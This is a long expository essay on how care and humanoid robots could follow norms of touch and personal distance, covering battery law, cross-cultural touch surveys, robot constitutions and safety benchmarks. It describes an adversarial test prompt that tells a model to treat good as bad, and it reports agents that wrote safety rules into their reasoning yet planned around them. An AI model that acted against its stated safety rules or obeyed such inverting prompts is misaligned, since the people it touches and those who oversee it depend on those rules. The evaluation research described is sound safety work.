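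If a robot dresses a man in his sleep without his consent, he might be able to sue even if he wakes up unhurt. In American law, battery is the tort of intentionally causing a harmful or offensive contact with another person. A contact is offensive if it would offend a reasonable sense of personal dignity, so the victim doesn't have to show pain or injury.

Not every unwelcome touch is battery. Zipursky's *Moore on Intent and Battery* (2013) gives the example of someone who gently taps a classmate on the shoulder and causes a severe reaction. This is not battery, because a gentle tap is not a harmful or offensive type of act. The same is probably true of a daughter slipping a cardigan onto her father. It may not be true of a humanoid robot handling a sleeping man, and a court would have little shared custom to help it decide.

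Intent is a harder question. *Understanding and Justifying Tort Law's Intent Doctrines* (Simons, 2026) defines it as purpose or knowledge. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes a rule that someone who acts knowing that a result is substantially certain counts as having wanted it. The daughter knew that a robot can't dress a man without touching him, so she intended the contact. American courts disagree about whether a defendant must also intend the contact to be harmful or offensive. If the court requires an intent to offend, she can answer that she expected him to be pleased.

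If the robot also steadies itself with a hand on his thigh, nobody ordered that contact. The manufacturer may be practically certain that one of its thousands of robots will touch someone this way, but courts generally require knowledge that it will happen to a particular person or to someone in a small group.

Ayres and Balkin worry that laws that depend on intention could leave no one liable for harm done through AI, because AI programs don't have intentions as humans do. They propose that courts presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and hold the people who design and use it to an objective standard such as reasonable care. Their examples are defamation and copyright, but the presumption would also apply when a robot touches someone.

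Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), thinks the worry about intentions is unfounded because an AI agent that can pursue ends in service of its goals can have an intention in the relevant sense, whether or not it is conscious. Gervais and Nay reach a similar conclusion for a different reason in *The Phantom Agent* (2026). They argue that intent in law has never been simply a mental state. Courts infer it from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds, so they could also attribute a robot's conduct to the people behind it without making the robot a legal person.

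Ramakrishnan sees a different gap. Negligence law protects people broadly against bodily injury and property damage, but it leaves some other interests mostly to the intentional torts. In his example, a shop's AI system malfunctions and has humanoid robots seize an innocent customer. She may have no claim against a developer who carelessly failed to test the system, because most courts recognise false imprisonment only when it is intentional. He doesn't apply this to battery, but a robot's painless hand on the thigh seems to fall into the same gap, because it causes no injury to support a negligence claim and no human intended it.

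He proposes a new duty for developers to take care not to release agents that do what would be an intentional tort if a human did it. His second proposal matters as much, because the father would struggle to prove carelessness inside an AI company. Under it, a jury could hear the case without further evidence of what the developer did wrong if the model's behaviour closely resembled an intentional tort.

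An older proposal, *Section 230 Immunity for Personal Robotics*, would make such a claim harder by limiting a manufacturer's legal risk where the owner instructed the robot to take the action at issue. If the daughter owns the robot, her father might have a claim only against her.

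## Differences between cultures and between individuals

Under the American law of battery, a touch is offensive if it offends a reasonable sense of dignity, and which touches do so may depend on where people live. A company that sells the same care robot in many countries could load a different set of contact norms for each country. Whether this would help depends on how much attitudes to touch vary between countries compared with within them.

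### Distance in 42 countries

For *Preferred Interpersonal Distances*, Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues (2017) surveyed 8,943 people in 42 countries, recruiting them in shopping malls, through advertisements and through personal contacts. Each participant saw a drawing of two figures at either end of a scale from 0 to 220 centimetres. Participants imagined being one of the figures and marked where the other should stop for a conversation to feel comfortable, once each for a stranger, an acquaintance and someone close to them.

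Countries differed significantly on all three distances, but they don't divide neatly into distant and close ones. Romanians wanted the most distance from strangers but among the least from people they knew well, according to MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017). The survey included only 56 Romanians, eight of them men. A robot using a Romanian default would need to determine whether the person sees it as a stranger.

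Hall, who described the four zones, also divided the world into "contact" cultures, such as those of southern Europe and Latin America, and "noncontact" cultures, such as those of northern Europe and Asia. Sorokowska and colleagues tested more specific explanations and found that for every extra degree Celsius in average temperature, people stood about 0.8 centimetres closer to strangers and 1.3 centimetres further from people they knew well. Women wanted nearly 4 centimetres more distance from strangers than men did. An age difference of 40 years added about 3 centimetres to the distance people wanted from acquaintances. National development, disease levels, population growth and favouritism towards one's own group had no significant effect.

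These effects are small compared with the differences between individuals. *Do Islanders Have a More Reactive Behavioral Immune System?* gives the survey's results for 614 people in Croatia, who on average wanted 109 centimetres between themselves and a stranger, with a standard deviation of 29 centimetres. If their answers follow a bell curve, about a third of them wanted a distance more than 29 centimetres above or below the average.

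Sorokowska and colleagues report worldwide average distances of 135 centimetres for strangers, 92 for acquaintances and 32 for close people, but these figures are probably not averages and would be a poor basis for a robot's default distances. They match the intercepts of the statistical models, which are predictions for an imaginary person aged zero in a country where the temperature and the development index are also zero. The Croatian average for a close person was 76 centimetres, more than twice the reported worldwide figure.

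Preferences also change over time. Researchers compared nearly 14,000 answers from surveys before and during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that preferred distances had increased by 54% by the middle of 2021. The increase appeared in every country surveyed and every type of relationship. A robot that used the distances from the 2013 survey would have come much too close to people in 2021, and one that used the 2021 distances might now stay too far away.

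### Touch between people who know each other

*Affective Interpersonal Touch in Close Relationships* (Sorokowska, Saluja and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 14,478 people in 45 countries about whether they had embraced, stroked, kissed or hugged their partner, friends or youngest child in the past week.

Some national differences were large. In Mexico, 88% of people who had met a male friend that week had touched him in at least one of these ways, compared with 29% in Poland. For partners, the average across countries was 93%, with a low of 57% in China.

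The researchers also counted how many of the four kinds of touch each person had used. Differences between countries accounted for 24.4% of the variation in touch between partners. The rest was variation among people in the same country, although some of that is measurement error. When 145 people in a pilot study answered the questionnaire twice over four weeks, the correlation between their answers was only 0.63.

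Only 24% of Chinese parents reported touching their youngest child in any of the four ways, compared with more than 85% in every other country, but the low figure may come from an unusual sample. The Chinese parents were on average ten years younger than those elsewhere, and the researchers left China out of their analysis of variation. A robot company that copied the 24% into a table of national norms would lose this context.

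*Cross-cultural similarity in relationship-specific social touching* (Suvilehto, Nummenmaa and colleagues, 2019) compared 386 people in Britain with 255 in Japan. Participants coloured in the parts of a body outline where each member of their social network, and a stranger, could touch them. They also rated their emotional bond with each person and how pleasant that person's touch would be.

Pleasantness accounted for 11.3% of the variation in how much of the body people coloured in, the emotional bond for 8.6%, and country for only 0.4%. About 80% remained unexplained. The toucher's sex also mattered more than country. Excluding partners, people allowed women to touch 18% of the body on average and men 12%, and Japanese women distinguished especially sharply between the two. People may therefore want to know the sex of a care robot's remote operator before it touches them.

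The 0.4% is for the total area, and differences in one part of the body can cancel out differences in another. British participants were more willing to be touched on the hands, arms and face, and Japanese participants on the legs, feet and bottom. The largest regional difference was for the hands. With no emotional bond, the model's estimate of how much of the hand others could touch was 14 percentage points higher in Britain, and the gap narrowed as the bond grew stronger. People in both countries mostly limited strangers to the hands, where a robot would also start, so a robot can't ignore culture even though the overall figure is small.

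Both touch studies relied on self-reports, and neither covered touch during care. Someone who hugs all her friends may still hate having a stranger wash her arm.

### Robots and people from different countries

Few studies have compared how people from different countries respond to a robot's approach. In an online survey from 2014, 181 people in China, the United States and Argentina judged how a robot should approach a group. They generally preferred the robot to stay out of people's intimate zone. Chinese participants considered shorter distances appropriate than Americans did, the opposite of what one would expect if China had a "noncontact" culture. This result also fits poorly with the low rates of touch that Chinese couples reported, so a national norm for touch may be a bad guide to the distance people want from a robot.

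A 2013 comparison of Germans and Arabs found that the two groups expected different distances between themselves and a robot. The researchers then had robots use those distances, but the results were inconclusive.

This evidence is more than ten years old, and it comes from a few countries and from robots that didn't touch anyone. People who judge a robot's approach on a screen can't feel crowded by it. Today's participants have also seen many more robots, at least in videos, and familiarity tends to reduce the distance people want.

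### Touch written by language models

A foundation model could supply cultural norms without anyone writing a table of them. *Exploring LLM-generated Culture-specific Affective Human-Robot Tactile Interaction* (Ren and Belpaeme, 2025) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The study asked the models to describe touches on the bare forearm and hand that would express 12 emotions in a Chinese, Belgian or unspecified setting. For anger, the examples included a swift slap on the back of the hand for Belgium and a quick, firm drag down the arm for China.

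Ninety people, in five groups of 18, then read descriptions of this kind, without seeing or feeling any touch. Half imagined a robot touching a person, and half imagined a person touching a robot. They chose which emotion each touch expressed, or "none of these", so guessing would be right one time in 13. They also said whether the touch was appropriate.

| Participants | Culture given to the model | Emotions recognised above chance, of 12 | "Inappropriate" when a robot touches a person | "Inappropriate" when a person touches a robot |
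|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Chinese | 6 | 29% | 12% |
| Chinese | Belgian | 2 | 35% | 30% |
| Belgian | Belgian | 6 | 29% | 12% |
| Belgian | Chinese | 1 | 40% | 19% |
| Unspecified | None | 6 | 27% | 10% |

When the culture matched, participants recognised anger, fear, love, gratitude, sympathy and surprise more often than chance, but not pride, envy or embarrassment. When the culture didn't match, recognition fell sharply and participants found more of the touches inappropriate. The paper's text and table differ on which emotions participants still recognised in that case. The statistical tests probably overstate the certainty of these results, because they treat each participant's 36 ratings as independent.

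The last row weakens the case for cultural tailoring. Participants who read touches for no particular culture recognised as many emotions as the matched groups, and found slightly fewer touches inappropriate. The comparison is rough because the groups were made up of different people, but it suggests that giving the model the right culture helped little, although giving it the wrong one did harm.

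Even with the right culture, participants rejected 29% of the touches by robots, and many found the touches too intimate or unnatural. Readers took a fingertip stroke from the elbow to the hand for love, and they often judged such touches inappropriate. Ren and Belpaeme deliberately did not tell the models to keep within moral or social limits, and newer models might do better. The test also covered only affective touch, whereas a model asked how to wash a forearm has a task to guide it.

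Naming a country also does little to make a model follow that country's preferences in a different kind of decision, whom a robot should help first. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) collected 57,600 such decisions from four language models, using scenarios set in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico and each country's main language. For example, a robot could comfort either a child or a grandparent, or give dementia therapy to either three residents or one.

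One audit compared models' decisions with those in the Moral Machine Experiment, in which about 2.3 million people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. The models tracked national differences nearly twice as well in English and Spanish as in Chinese and Japanese. Asking a model to reason first sometimes made its performance worse, while giving it contrasting examples from different cultures helped most consistently. The audit didn't cover touch. Its benchmark also describes national tendencies, so a model that matched it perfectly could still be wrong about the individuals a robot encounters.

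### A national average, a cautious distance or a question

The following example compares three ways a robot could choose its distance. Suppose countries A and B have equal populations. On average, people prefer a stranger to stop 100 centimetres away in country A and 120 centimetres away in country B. Within each country, preferences follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 centimetres, close to the Croatian figure.

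The two curves overlap by about 74%. If we pick one person at random from each country, there is a 32% chance that the person from A wants more space than the person from B. Nationality accounts for a tenth of the total variation.

If a robot always stops at a distance that is b centimetres away from the national average, and σ is the standard deviation, its average error is

E = σ√(2/π) × exp(−b²/2σ²) + b × [1 − 2Φ(−b/σ)]

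where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a robot that uses the correct national average, b is zero and the error is 30 × 0.798, or 23.9 centimetres. For a robot that stops at 110 centimetres for everyone, b is 10 and the error is 25.3. Knowing someone's nationality therefore saves 1.3 centimetres. If the gap between the countries were 40 centimetres instead of 20, it would save about 5.

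For the single question, the robot waits well back, shines a light on the floor 110 centimetres from the person and asks, "Shall I stop nearer to you than that, or further away?" It then chooses a distance within the half of the range that the person picked. It can aim for the middle of that half, at 89 or 131 centimetres, or more cautiously stop further away, at 110 or 160.

| Rule | Average error (cm) | People the robot comes too close to |
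|---|---|---|
| 110 cm for everyone | 25.3 | 50% |
| Correct national average | 23.9 | 50% |
| The other country's average | 29.1 | 50% (75% in B, 25% in A) |
| 160 cm for everyone | 51.5 | 6% |
| One question, then 89 or 131 cm | 15.0 | 50% |
| One question, then 110 or 160 cm | 26.5 | 6% |

The average preferred distance is a poor default for avoiding offence, because half the population wants more space. The universal cautious distance brings the robot too close to few people, but leaves it half a metre too far from the typical person, which is awkward for talking and useless for handing someone a cup. A robot that asks the question and then chooses the cautious distance comes too close to equally few people and has about half the error. Tailoring the cautious distance to each country without asking would reduce the average error by less than 3 centimetres.

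The question works this well only if people answer it correctly. But those who find it hard to answer probably want a distance near the light, so a wrong answer does them little harm. People can also correct the robot afterwards, and it can remember the correction. The calculation doesn't help with someone who can't answer, such as a person with advanced dementia. The robot would then have to rely on a cautious distance and on carers who know the person.

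### Do cultural defaults prevent offence?

Supporters of cultural defaults can point out that a robot has to choose where to stand, where to look and how to greet people before anyone has told it anything. If its designers ignore culture, the robot will probably follow the customs they grew up with, or Hall's distances, which are based mostly on Americans.

Asking can also cause offence. In an experiment on robots that made recommendations, Chinese participants found a robot more likeable and trustworthy when it communicated indirectly, whereas indirect communication made Germans less inclined to accept its advice. Germans might similarly respond better than Chinese people to a blunt question about distance. *S.E.A.G.R* (Hussain, Bhura and colleagues, 2026) also cites research in which Egyptian and Japanese participants found a robot more acceptable and felt less discomfort when its greeting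 fitted their culture.

Opponents of setting defaults by nationality object that this treats people as typical members of a group. A man born in Poland may have lived in Mexico for 40 years. The two countries are at opposite ends of the survey on touching male friends, and knowing where he was born and where he lives is not enough to tell whether he likes a hand on his shoulder. SPSP, a society of social and personality psychologists, also notes in its summary of the touch survey that individual factors can greatly increase or restrict how much people touch.

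A robot also has to find out the person's nationality. If it guesses from a face, a name or an accent, it will make mistakes, often repeatedly with the same people. Someone whose family has lived in a country for three generations may be greeted as a foreigner by every robot they meet. In the example with two countries, a robot that guesses must be correct about 74% of the time to match the average error of one that stops at 110 centimetres for everyone.

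Hussain and colleagues designed a greeting robot that scans a visitor's conference badge and looks up the nationality they gave at registration. It never infers culture from appearance. The robot bows to visitors from Japan, offers a handshake to Americans and Germans, and nods to the French. If it can't match the badge, it nods, says hello and keeps a conservative distance.

The design still has the stereotyping problem, since a Japanese visitor may not want a bow from a robot. Hussain and colleagues worry that such a gesture could look like a parody, and they suggest letting visitors choose their greeting when they register. The badge could store that choice, which would make the nationality lookup unnecessary for anyone who answers. They built a prototype but haven't tested it with users. In the prototype, only the greeting depends on nationality, and the distance limits are 0.5 to 2.5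 metres for everyone.

The stereotyping objection is strongest in homes and care settings, where robots have to touch people but usually have time to ask them what they prefer. In an airport, a robot can't ask everyone who walks past, but it rarely needs to touch them. It can nod, speak the local language and keep a cautious distance. If a traveller holds out a hand, the robot can shake it without knowing where the traveller comes from.

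Cultural knowledge is more useful for deciding what to ask users than for predicting their answers. The British and Japanese results are a good reason to ask new users whether a man or a woman may steer the robot, and to ask about touch on the hands instead of assuming it is harmless. A developer could include both questions in the setup for every customer in every country.

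## Contact rules written in words for a model

When a robot asks the father how he wants to be touched, he might say "Leave my neck alone." A developer could pass those words straight to the embodied-reasoning model, along with rules that the robot's maker wrote for everyone. A robot constitution is a list of such rules, written in ordinary language and given to the model that directs a robot.

The idea of giving robots rules written in words is much older than the means to carry it out. Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, published in a 1942 story, require a robot to protect people from harm, obey orders and protect itself, in that order of priority. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) quotes roboticists' answer in 2009 to the question of why they didn't build these laws into robots: "they are in English – how the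 heck do you program that?" With a foundation model, a developer can put the English rules directly into the prompt.

The method comes from Constitutional AI (2022), in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. AutoRT (Ahn et al., 2024) brought it to robots by having the language model in charge of the robot criticise its own proposals using a constitution of safety rules and rules about what the robot's body could do. People wrote this constitution by hand, and Sermanet and colleagues argue that a handwritten list can't cover the many rare dangerous situations a robot could face.

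### Rules made from pictures

Sermanet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had models write the rules instead. They started with video frames of homes and offices, filmed by robots and by people wearing cameras. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, suggested a change that would make the scene riskier, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then invented several contexts for the new picture. For each context, it wrote good, neutral and bad instructions, along with rules to prevent the bad ones. A picture with an added chainsaw led to the rule "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

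The contexts are included because whether an instruction is right depends on the robot's job. Picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg makes sense for a demolition robot, but not for a robot butler clearing the table.

This process produces thousands of overlapping rules. The most successful way to combine them was to go through the list and keep a rule only if the constitution didn't already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict.

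The model receives the picture, the context, the constitution and an instruction, and answers whether the instruction violates the constitution. It also gives a reason, a corrected instruction and the number of the relevant rule. In one example, someone told a robot chef to leave the kitchen with the stove on. Gemini classed this as a violation, cited a rule about fire hazards, and suggested turning off the stove first. A family could read the rule that stopped their robot and change it, which they can't do with the weights of a neural network.

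### Amendments

Rules that sound right can fail when a robot applies them literally. A robot surgeon that strictly followed Asimov's first law might refuse to perform a life-saving operation because it would have to cut the patient. Sermanet and colleagues therefore had a language model look for a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, amend the rule to handle it, and repeat until it found no more such situations. In the surgeon's case, the amendment replaced the absolute ban on harm with a duty to minimise it.

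They measured alignment, the share of instructions that the model and human raters classed the same way, as desirable or undesirable. They tested each constitution under normal conditions and under adversarial ones, in which the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to follow its constitution strictly. The headline figures are averages across the two conditions.

| Constitution | Length (characters) | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
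|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws after ten amendments | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules after five amendments | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules after ten amendments | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

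The best constitution averaged 84.3%, compared with 58.6% without a constitution, but most of the gain came in the adversarial mode. Under normal conditions, the best constitution added only about 4 percentage points, and the 32 generated rules made the model worse until they were amended. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because a model without a constitution had to answer the vaguer question of whether the instruction was desirable. Sermanet and colleagues compared 339 constitutions on the same questions, so part of the best one's lead is probably luck.

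Amending isn't reliably good either. It raised the 32 generated rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, but it lowered Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

The adversarial mode shows which rules depend on the model's own judgement, though it may seem far-fetched for a home. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a rule against leaving a fenced area, which a model can check without any sense of right and wrong. The same is true of "Keep your hands off his neck", but a model with a distorted idea of respect would misapply "Treat him with respect".

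Specific rules take up space, however. At roughly four characters per token (the units in which language models process text), the best constitution is about 75,000 tokens long. Google DeepMind gives a limit of 128,000 tokens for Gemini Robotics ER 2, so the constitution would fill more than half of it before any images of the room were added. A constitution of 32 rules drawn from science fiction was only 12,545 characters long and did nearly as well, scoring 82.3%.

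These 2025 results all come from Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is now an old model. A newer model would probably agree with people more often without a constitution, so adding the rules would improve agreement less.

### How much of the data is about touching people

The questions and rules belong to ASIMOV, a collection of about 2.9 million instructions. Human raters judged 1,140 of them. The published statistics group the instructions only by source and format, so the share that involves physical contact with people is unknown.

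Probably only a small share of the instructions concern a robot touching a person. About 79% derive from reports by American hospital emergency departments, which Gemini turned into scenarios told mostly by the injured person. In the sample reports, someone grabs a hot flat iron, someone steps on a nail and someone cuts a finger on kitchen tongs, all without being touched by anyone else. The picture-based part has some robots near people. In one example, a young child watches a recycling robot, and the instruction is to ignore the child and crush the rubbish with the gripper. This example is about injury, so it provides little evidence on whether a model knows where a robot may put its hand on an adult who is in no danger.

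Some of the generated rules concern contact. One requires the robot to move slowly and predictably near people, and another prohibits it from swinging its arm at high speed near anyone. A third reads, "I should communicate clearly and obtain consent before performing any actions." Taken literally, this would make the robot ask before picking up a cup. It also doesn't specify whose consent the robot needs, so a model could treat the daughter's order as enough. None of the three mentions a body part or a force.

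### Injuries, robot limits and video

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) describe the three tests in ASIMOV-2.0, the successor. They tested the main models available in September 2025.

The injury test consists of 319 written scenarios, again based on hospital reports. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. They did worse at predicting the effects of an action. The top models were right 74% of the time about whether an action would increase or reduce the risk, and 66% of the time about how severe the most likely injury would be afterwards. Predicting these effects matters more for a robot than identifying hazards, because a robot has to choose actions.

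The constraint test checks whether a model applies a written limit to what it sees. For example, the prompt limits the robot to lifting 20 kilograms, and the model has to point to the objects in a picture that the robot may lift. It fails if any of its points lands on a forbidden object. Across 164 pairs of pictures and limits, violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. The limits concern things like payload and gripper shape, not people's bodies, but a rule like "touch only his arm" also requires the model to match a sentence to a place in an image.

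For the video test, the researchers generated 287 clips of accidents and asked models to identify the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.75 seconds on average. A robot hand moving at 25 centimetres a second covers about 19 centimetres in that time. Models also recognised risks less accurately in video than in text, by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5.

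Models did better when they had more time to reason before answering. Jindal and colleagues also trained models on written reasoning about a robot's limits, and these models beat all the leading models on the constraint test. However, the smaller, faster models that could run on a robot generally scored lower than the large ones, and a robot with its hand on someone's arm can't always wait for a long chain of reasoning.

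### Gemini Robotics 2

Constitutions have moved from research into Google's robot models. *Towards Agentic Robots*, a survey from October 2026, reports that Gemini Robotics' developers tested the original model with ASIMOV and added constitutions and safety training to it. The survey does not cover version 2.

With version 2, in July 2026, Google DeepMind published a safety report and another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the planning model as supervisor of a VLA. Parada says it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, can predict whether a task is possible, and asks a human for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help matters most for contact norms. If the father mumbles something that could be a yes, the robot should ask again rather than assume the likelier meaning.

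A separate human-proximity test measures whether a model notices people nearby. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 did better on this test than its predecessor, ER 1.6, and other leading models, and also did better at following safety instructions. A ranking doesn't show how often the best model misses someone, which a household needs to know more than the ranking itself.

A good score also does not make stopping for people a safety-rated function, meaning one that engineers have shown fails rarely enough for people's safety to depend on it. Google DeepMind stated that the stopping behavior in Gemini Robotics 1.5 had no such guarantee. It described its safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that the other slices should cover. The model's halt is one of these safeguards, and a robot in a home would need others that work even when the model fails to detect a person.

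### Stating a norm, applying it and perceiving contact

To follow a contact norm, a model has to recall the norm, judge whether it applies to the situation, and detect what the robot's body is touching. A high score on one of these abilities is weak evidence of the others.

Models are good at stating norms, but they don't always act on them. Gemini produced the rule about consent without being asked for one on that subject, and models from 2025 already identified most injury risks in text. But *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents for robots, describes an experiment called SafeHarness in which agents had instructions to avoid obstacles. Without additional software to check them, the agents still knocked obstacles out of place in most episodes. One agent discussed the obstacles in its written reasoning but didn't account for them in its plans. Likewise, a robot could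 write "avoid the neck" in its notes and then choose a path for the collar that crosses the neck.

Judging which norm applies is harder. Sermanet and colleagues tested a "Constitution Officer", a Gemini model that monitored a live video call and checked instructions against its rules. It allowed a user to cut a banana with a knife and objected to using the knife on a hand. On another occasion it objected to cutting a banana because it wrongly applied a rule about fragile items. A care robot with a rule against touching "injured skin" could similarly apply the rule to a freckle or fail to apply it to a bruise.

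The main ASIMOV scores are weaker evidence than they seem that a model can judge an instruction from what it sees. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that a model can often tell whether an instruction in the generated picture set is bad without looking at the picture, as with swinging a chainsaw around. They made a small extra set in which the picture is essential. For example, "Place finger under this" is harmless or dangerous depending on what "this" is. Most contact norms depend on the situation in the same way. Whether "Put your hand on his shoulder" is acceptable depends on whether he is awake, whether the shoulder is sore and what he said a minute ago.

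Some of the facts that decide which norm applies aren't visible. Sermanet and colleagues give the example of a robot that is told to deliver a cake that is really a bomb. No constitution can help the robot if it has only text to go on. Permission can have the same problem. If the daughter types "Dad says it's fine", a rule requiring his consent won't help the robot discover that he has been asleep all afternoon.

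*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) presents TouchSafeBench, a benchmark for perceiving contact. It uses 2,940 simulated episodes in which a four-legged Spot robot shares a home with a person. In one task, a model sees images from three moments and must decide whether the robot is safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. In the other, it must warn of a collision up to about a second ahead.

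Their main measure is macro-F1. For each of the three answers, they calculate

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of clips to which the model correctly gave that answer, FP the number to which it wrongly gave it, and FN the number of clips where that answer was right but the model gave another. Macro-F1 is the average of the three F1 scores. It penalises a model that neglects one of the answers. In a test with 150 clips of each kind, a model that calls everything safe is right a third of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 17%.

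GPT-5.5 achieved the best result, 56%, with images from all four cameras. A human expert who judged a sample of the same clips reached 74%. On average, the models recognised only 39% of the clips in which the robot was touching the person. ER 1.6 raised fewer false alarms than the general-purpose models when the robot passed close to someone without touching them, but its macro-F1 was no higher. When GPT-5.5 judged from real recordings whether a robot and a person were within a metre of each other, it was right 52% of the time, about the same as random guessing. Wang and colleagues tested the models of early 2026, so ER 2 and other newer models may do better.

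A dressing robot would need more than this benchmark tests. The robot touches the person throughout the task, so the model has to know where and how hard, which is difficult to tell from camera images. The human expert also had trouble using only cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, partly because a light contact leaves no visible trace. The robot's skin, fingers or joints have to sense the contact and send the model a reading, such as "left hand, forearm, 3 newtons".

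*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) is a benchmark for language models that direct a humanoid robot. A depth camera measures how far away the person is, and both the model and a separate monitor receive the measurement. The model gets its safety rules once, at the start of the session. They include rules to slow down and then stop as a person comes closer. The camera is not safety-rated, so another rule requires the robot to stop whenever the camera disconnects. A touch sensor would need the same rule, because it could read zero both when it has failed and when the robot's hand is touching nothing.

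### One rule for the cardigan

Suppose the daughter writes this rule for the robot: "When you help Dad get dressed, touch him gently, only on his hands, arms, shoulders and upper back, and stop if he objects." This rule is better than most people would write, but it leaves gaps in all seven fields of a contact norm.

| Field | What the rule settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who touches | The robot | Whether a remote operator may take over |
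| Who is touched | Her father | How the robot tells him from his brother |
| Body region | Hands, arms, shoulders, upper back | Whether the nape, under the collar, is part of the upper back |
| Purpose | Getting dressed | Whether this includes brushing crumbs off the cardigan afterwards |
| Force and duration | "Gently" | Every number |
| Distance and approach | Nothing | How near, how fast and from which side |
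| Permission | He can end the contact | Whether he has to agree to it first |

The last gap is the most serious. A robot that followed this rule literally would dress a man while he slept, because he hadn't objected.

The amendment procedure can be applied to this rule too, without a language model. The sleeping father is the first counterexample, so the daughter could add "only after he has said yes while awake". Then he dozes off with one arm in a sleeve, and she adds "and pause if he seems to fall asleep". Then he topples forward, and she has to add an exception that lets the robot catch him by the chest. After a few rounds, she has a paragraph that she would struggle to check. It would be better for the developer to keep the permission state and the list of allowed regions as separate settings that the program can enforce, and to use words for what is hard to put in a setting, such as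 whether brushing off crumbs counts as dressing.

The developer has to turn "gently" into a limit in newtons for the controller, and no single number fits the whole task. Cody, the robot that wiped people's forearms, had a target force of 1 to 3 newtons. A relaxed forearm and hand weigh roughly 1.5 kilograms, so a robot might need up to 15 newtons to lift the father's arm towards the sleeve, and it could not dress him with a 3-newton limit. But at the jaw, one in ten of the healthy volunteers in Mainz had felt pain by 9 newtons. The developer therefore needs at least one limit for pressing on the arm, a higher one for supporting it from below, and a ban on pressing on the face or neck.

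A starting guess for the pressing limit is 5 newtons. With the soft controller setting of 200 newtons per metre, the hand reaches this limit when its target is 2.5 centimetres beneath the skin. With the stiff setting of 2,000, it reaches the limit at only 2.5 millimetres, which is less than a camera's likely error in locating an arm under wool. "Gently" therefore also means a soft setting. It also needs a separate limit on how hard the robot pulls the sleeve, and a time limit, because a push that is fine for a second can be unpleasant for a minute.

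### When two rules conflict

Two clear rules can also conflict. One constitution that Sermanet and colleagues generated includes both the rule about obtaining consent before any action and a rule to follow instructions carefully. A robot can't follow both when the daughter orders it to dress her sleeping father. The same constitution begins with a rule always to put people's safety and well-being first, which conflicts with the consent rule when he topples forward.

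Asimov's 1942 story is about a conflict of this kind. A robot ordered to fetch fuel from a dangerous place runs in circles, approaching to obey the order and retreating to avoid the danger. The equivalent for a robot with its hands near someone's face would be to hover, which bothered the people who wore robot arms in the study by Zhou and colleagues.

Ranking the rules by priority, as Asimov did, settles only some conflicts. Neither "safety first" nor "consent first" is right every time a person falls, because the robot has to treat someone who hasn't answered yet differently from someone who has said no.

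The household should settle such conflicts in advance. A man slumping out of a chair may reach the floor in about a second, and ER 2 receives at most one camera frame in that time. If the model first has to detect the fall, find the two rules and compare them, he will reach the floor before it finishes. The decision to catch him has to be stored in faster software that can act without consulting the constitution.

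## Learning contact norms from people

To follow the daughter's rule that it must touch her father "gently", the robot needs a number for each part of his body, and nobody in the family knows those numbers. A robot can learn such details from people in four ways. In a demonstration, someone shows it how to do the task. In a physical correction, someone pushes the robot's arm while it is moving. A stated preference is what a person says they want, before or during the task. A rating is a score they give afterwards.

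| Source | Example | What it reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A therapist eases an arm into a sleeve | Where a skilled person puts their hands, in what order and, with touch sensors, how hard | Whether the patient agreed to it or liked it |
| Physical correction | The father pushes the robot's hand away from his collar | That something about this movement is wrong | Which aspect is wrong, and whether he wants a different movement or none at all |
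| Stated preference | "Leave my neck alone" | What is forbidden, and for which purposes, before any contact | How a touch will feel when it happens |
| Rating | 4 out of 5 for comfort | Whether the whole experience was acceptable | Which touch lowered the score |

Robots can also learn little about prohibitions from demonstrations. If nobody touches the neck in 300 recordings, a rule may forbid it, or people may have had no reason to touch it.

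### Demonstrations with nobody to touch

Developers usually train a VLA by behaviour cloning, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). The model sees the images and instruction from a recorded demonstration and learns to reproduce the demonstrator's action. The recordings seldom show robots touching people, so they give the model few examples from which to learn contact norms.

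AgiBot World, one of the largest collections, has more than a million recordings of 217 tasks in homes, shops, factories, restaurants and offices. *RxBrain* (2026) describes it as a source of gripper-object manipulation. *VLA-Δ* (2026) combines three collections and prioritizes recordings in which a robot approaches, grasps, carries, places and releases something. Even data meant for care can be about objects. The 1,500 recordings in *Dataset Card for CareManip (HDF5 Format)* show a robot arm picking up, placing and pushing things on a table. *Open-H-Embodiment* (2026) covers healthcare robots, but 618 of its roughly 780 hours come from surgical systems, and those recordings are little help for learning to wash someone who is awake.

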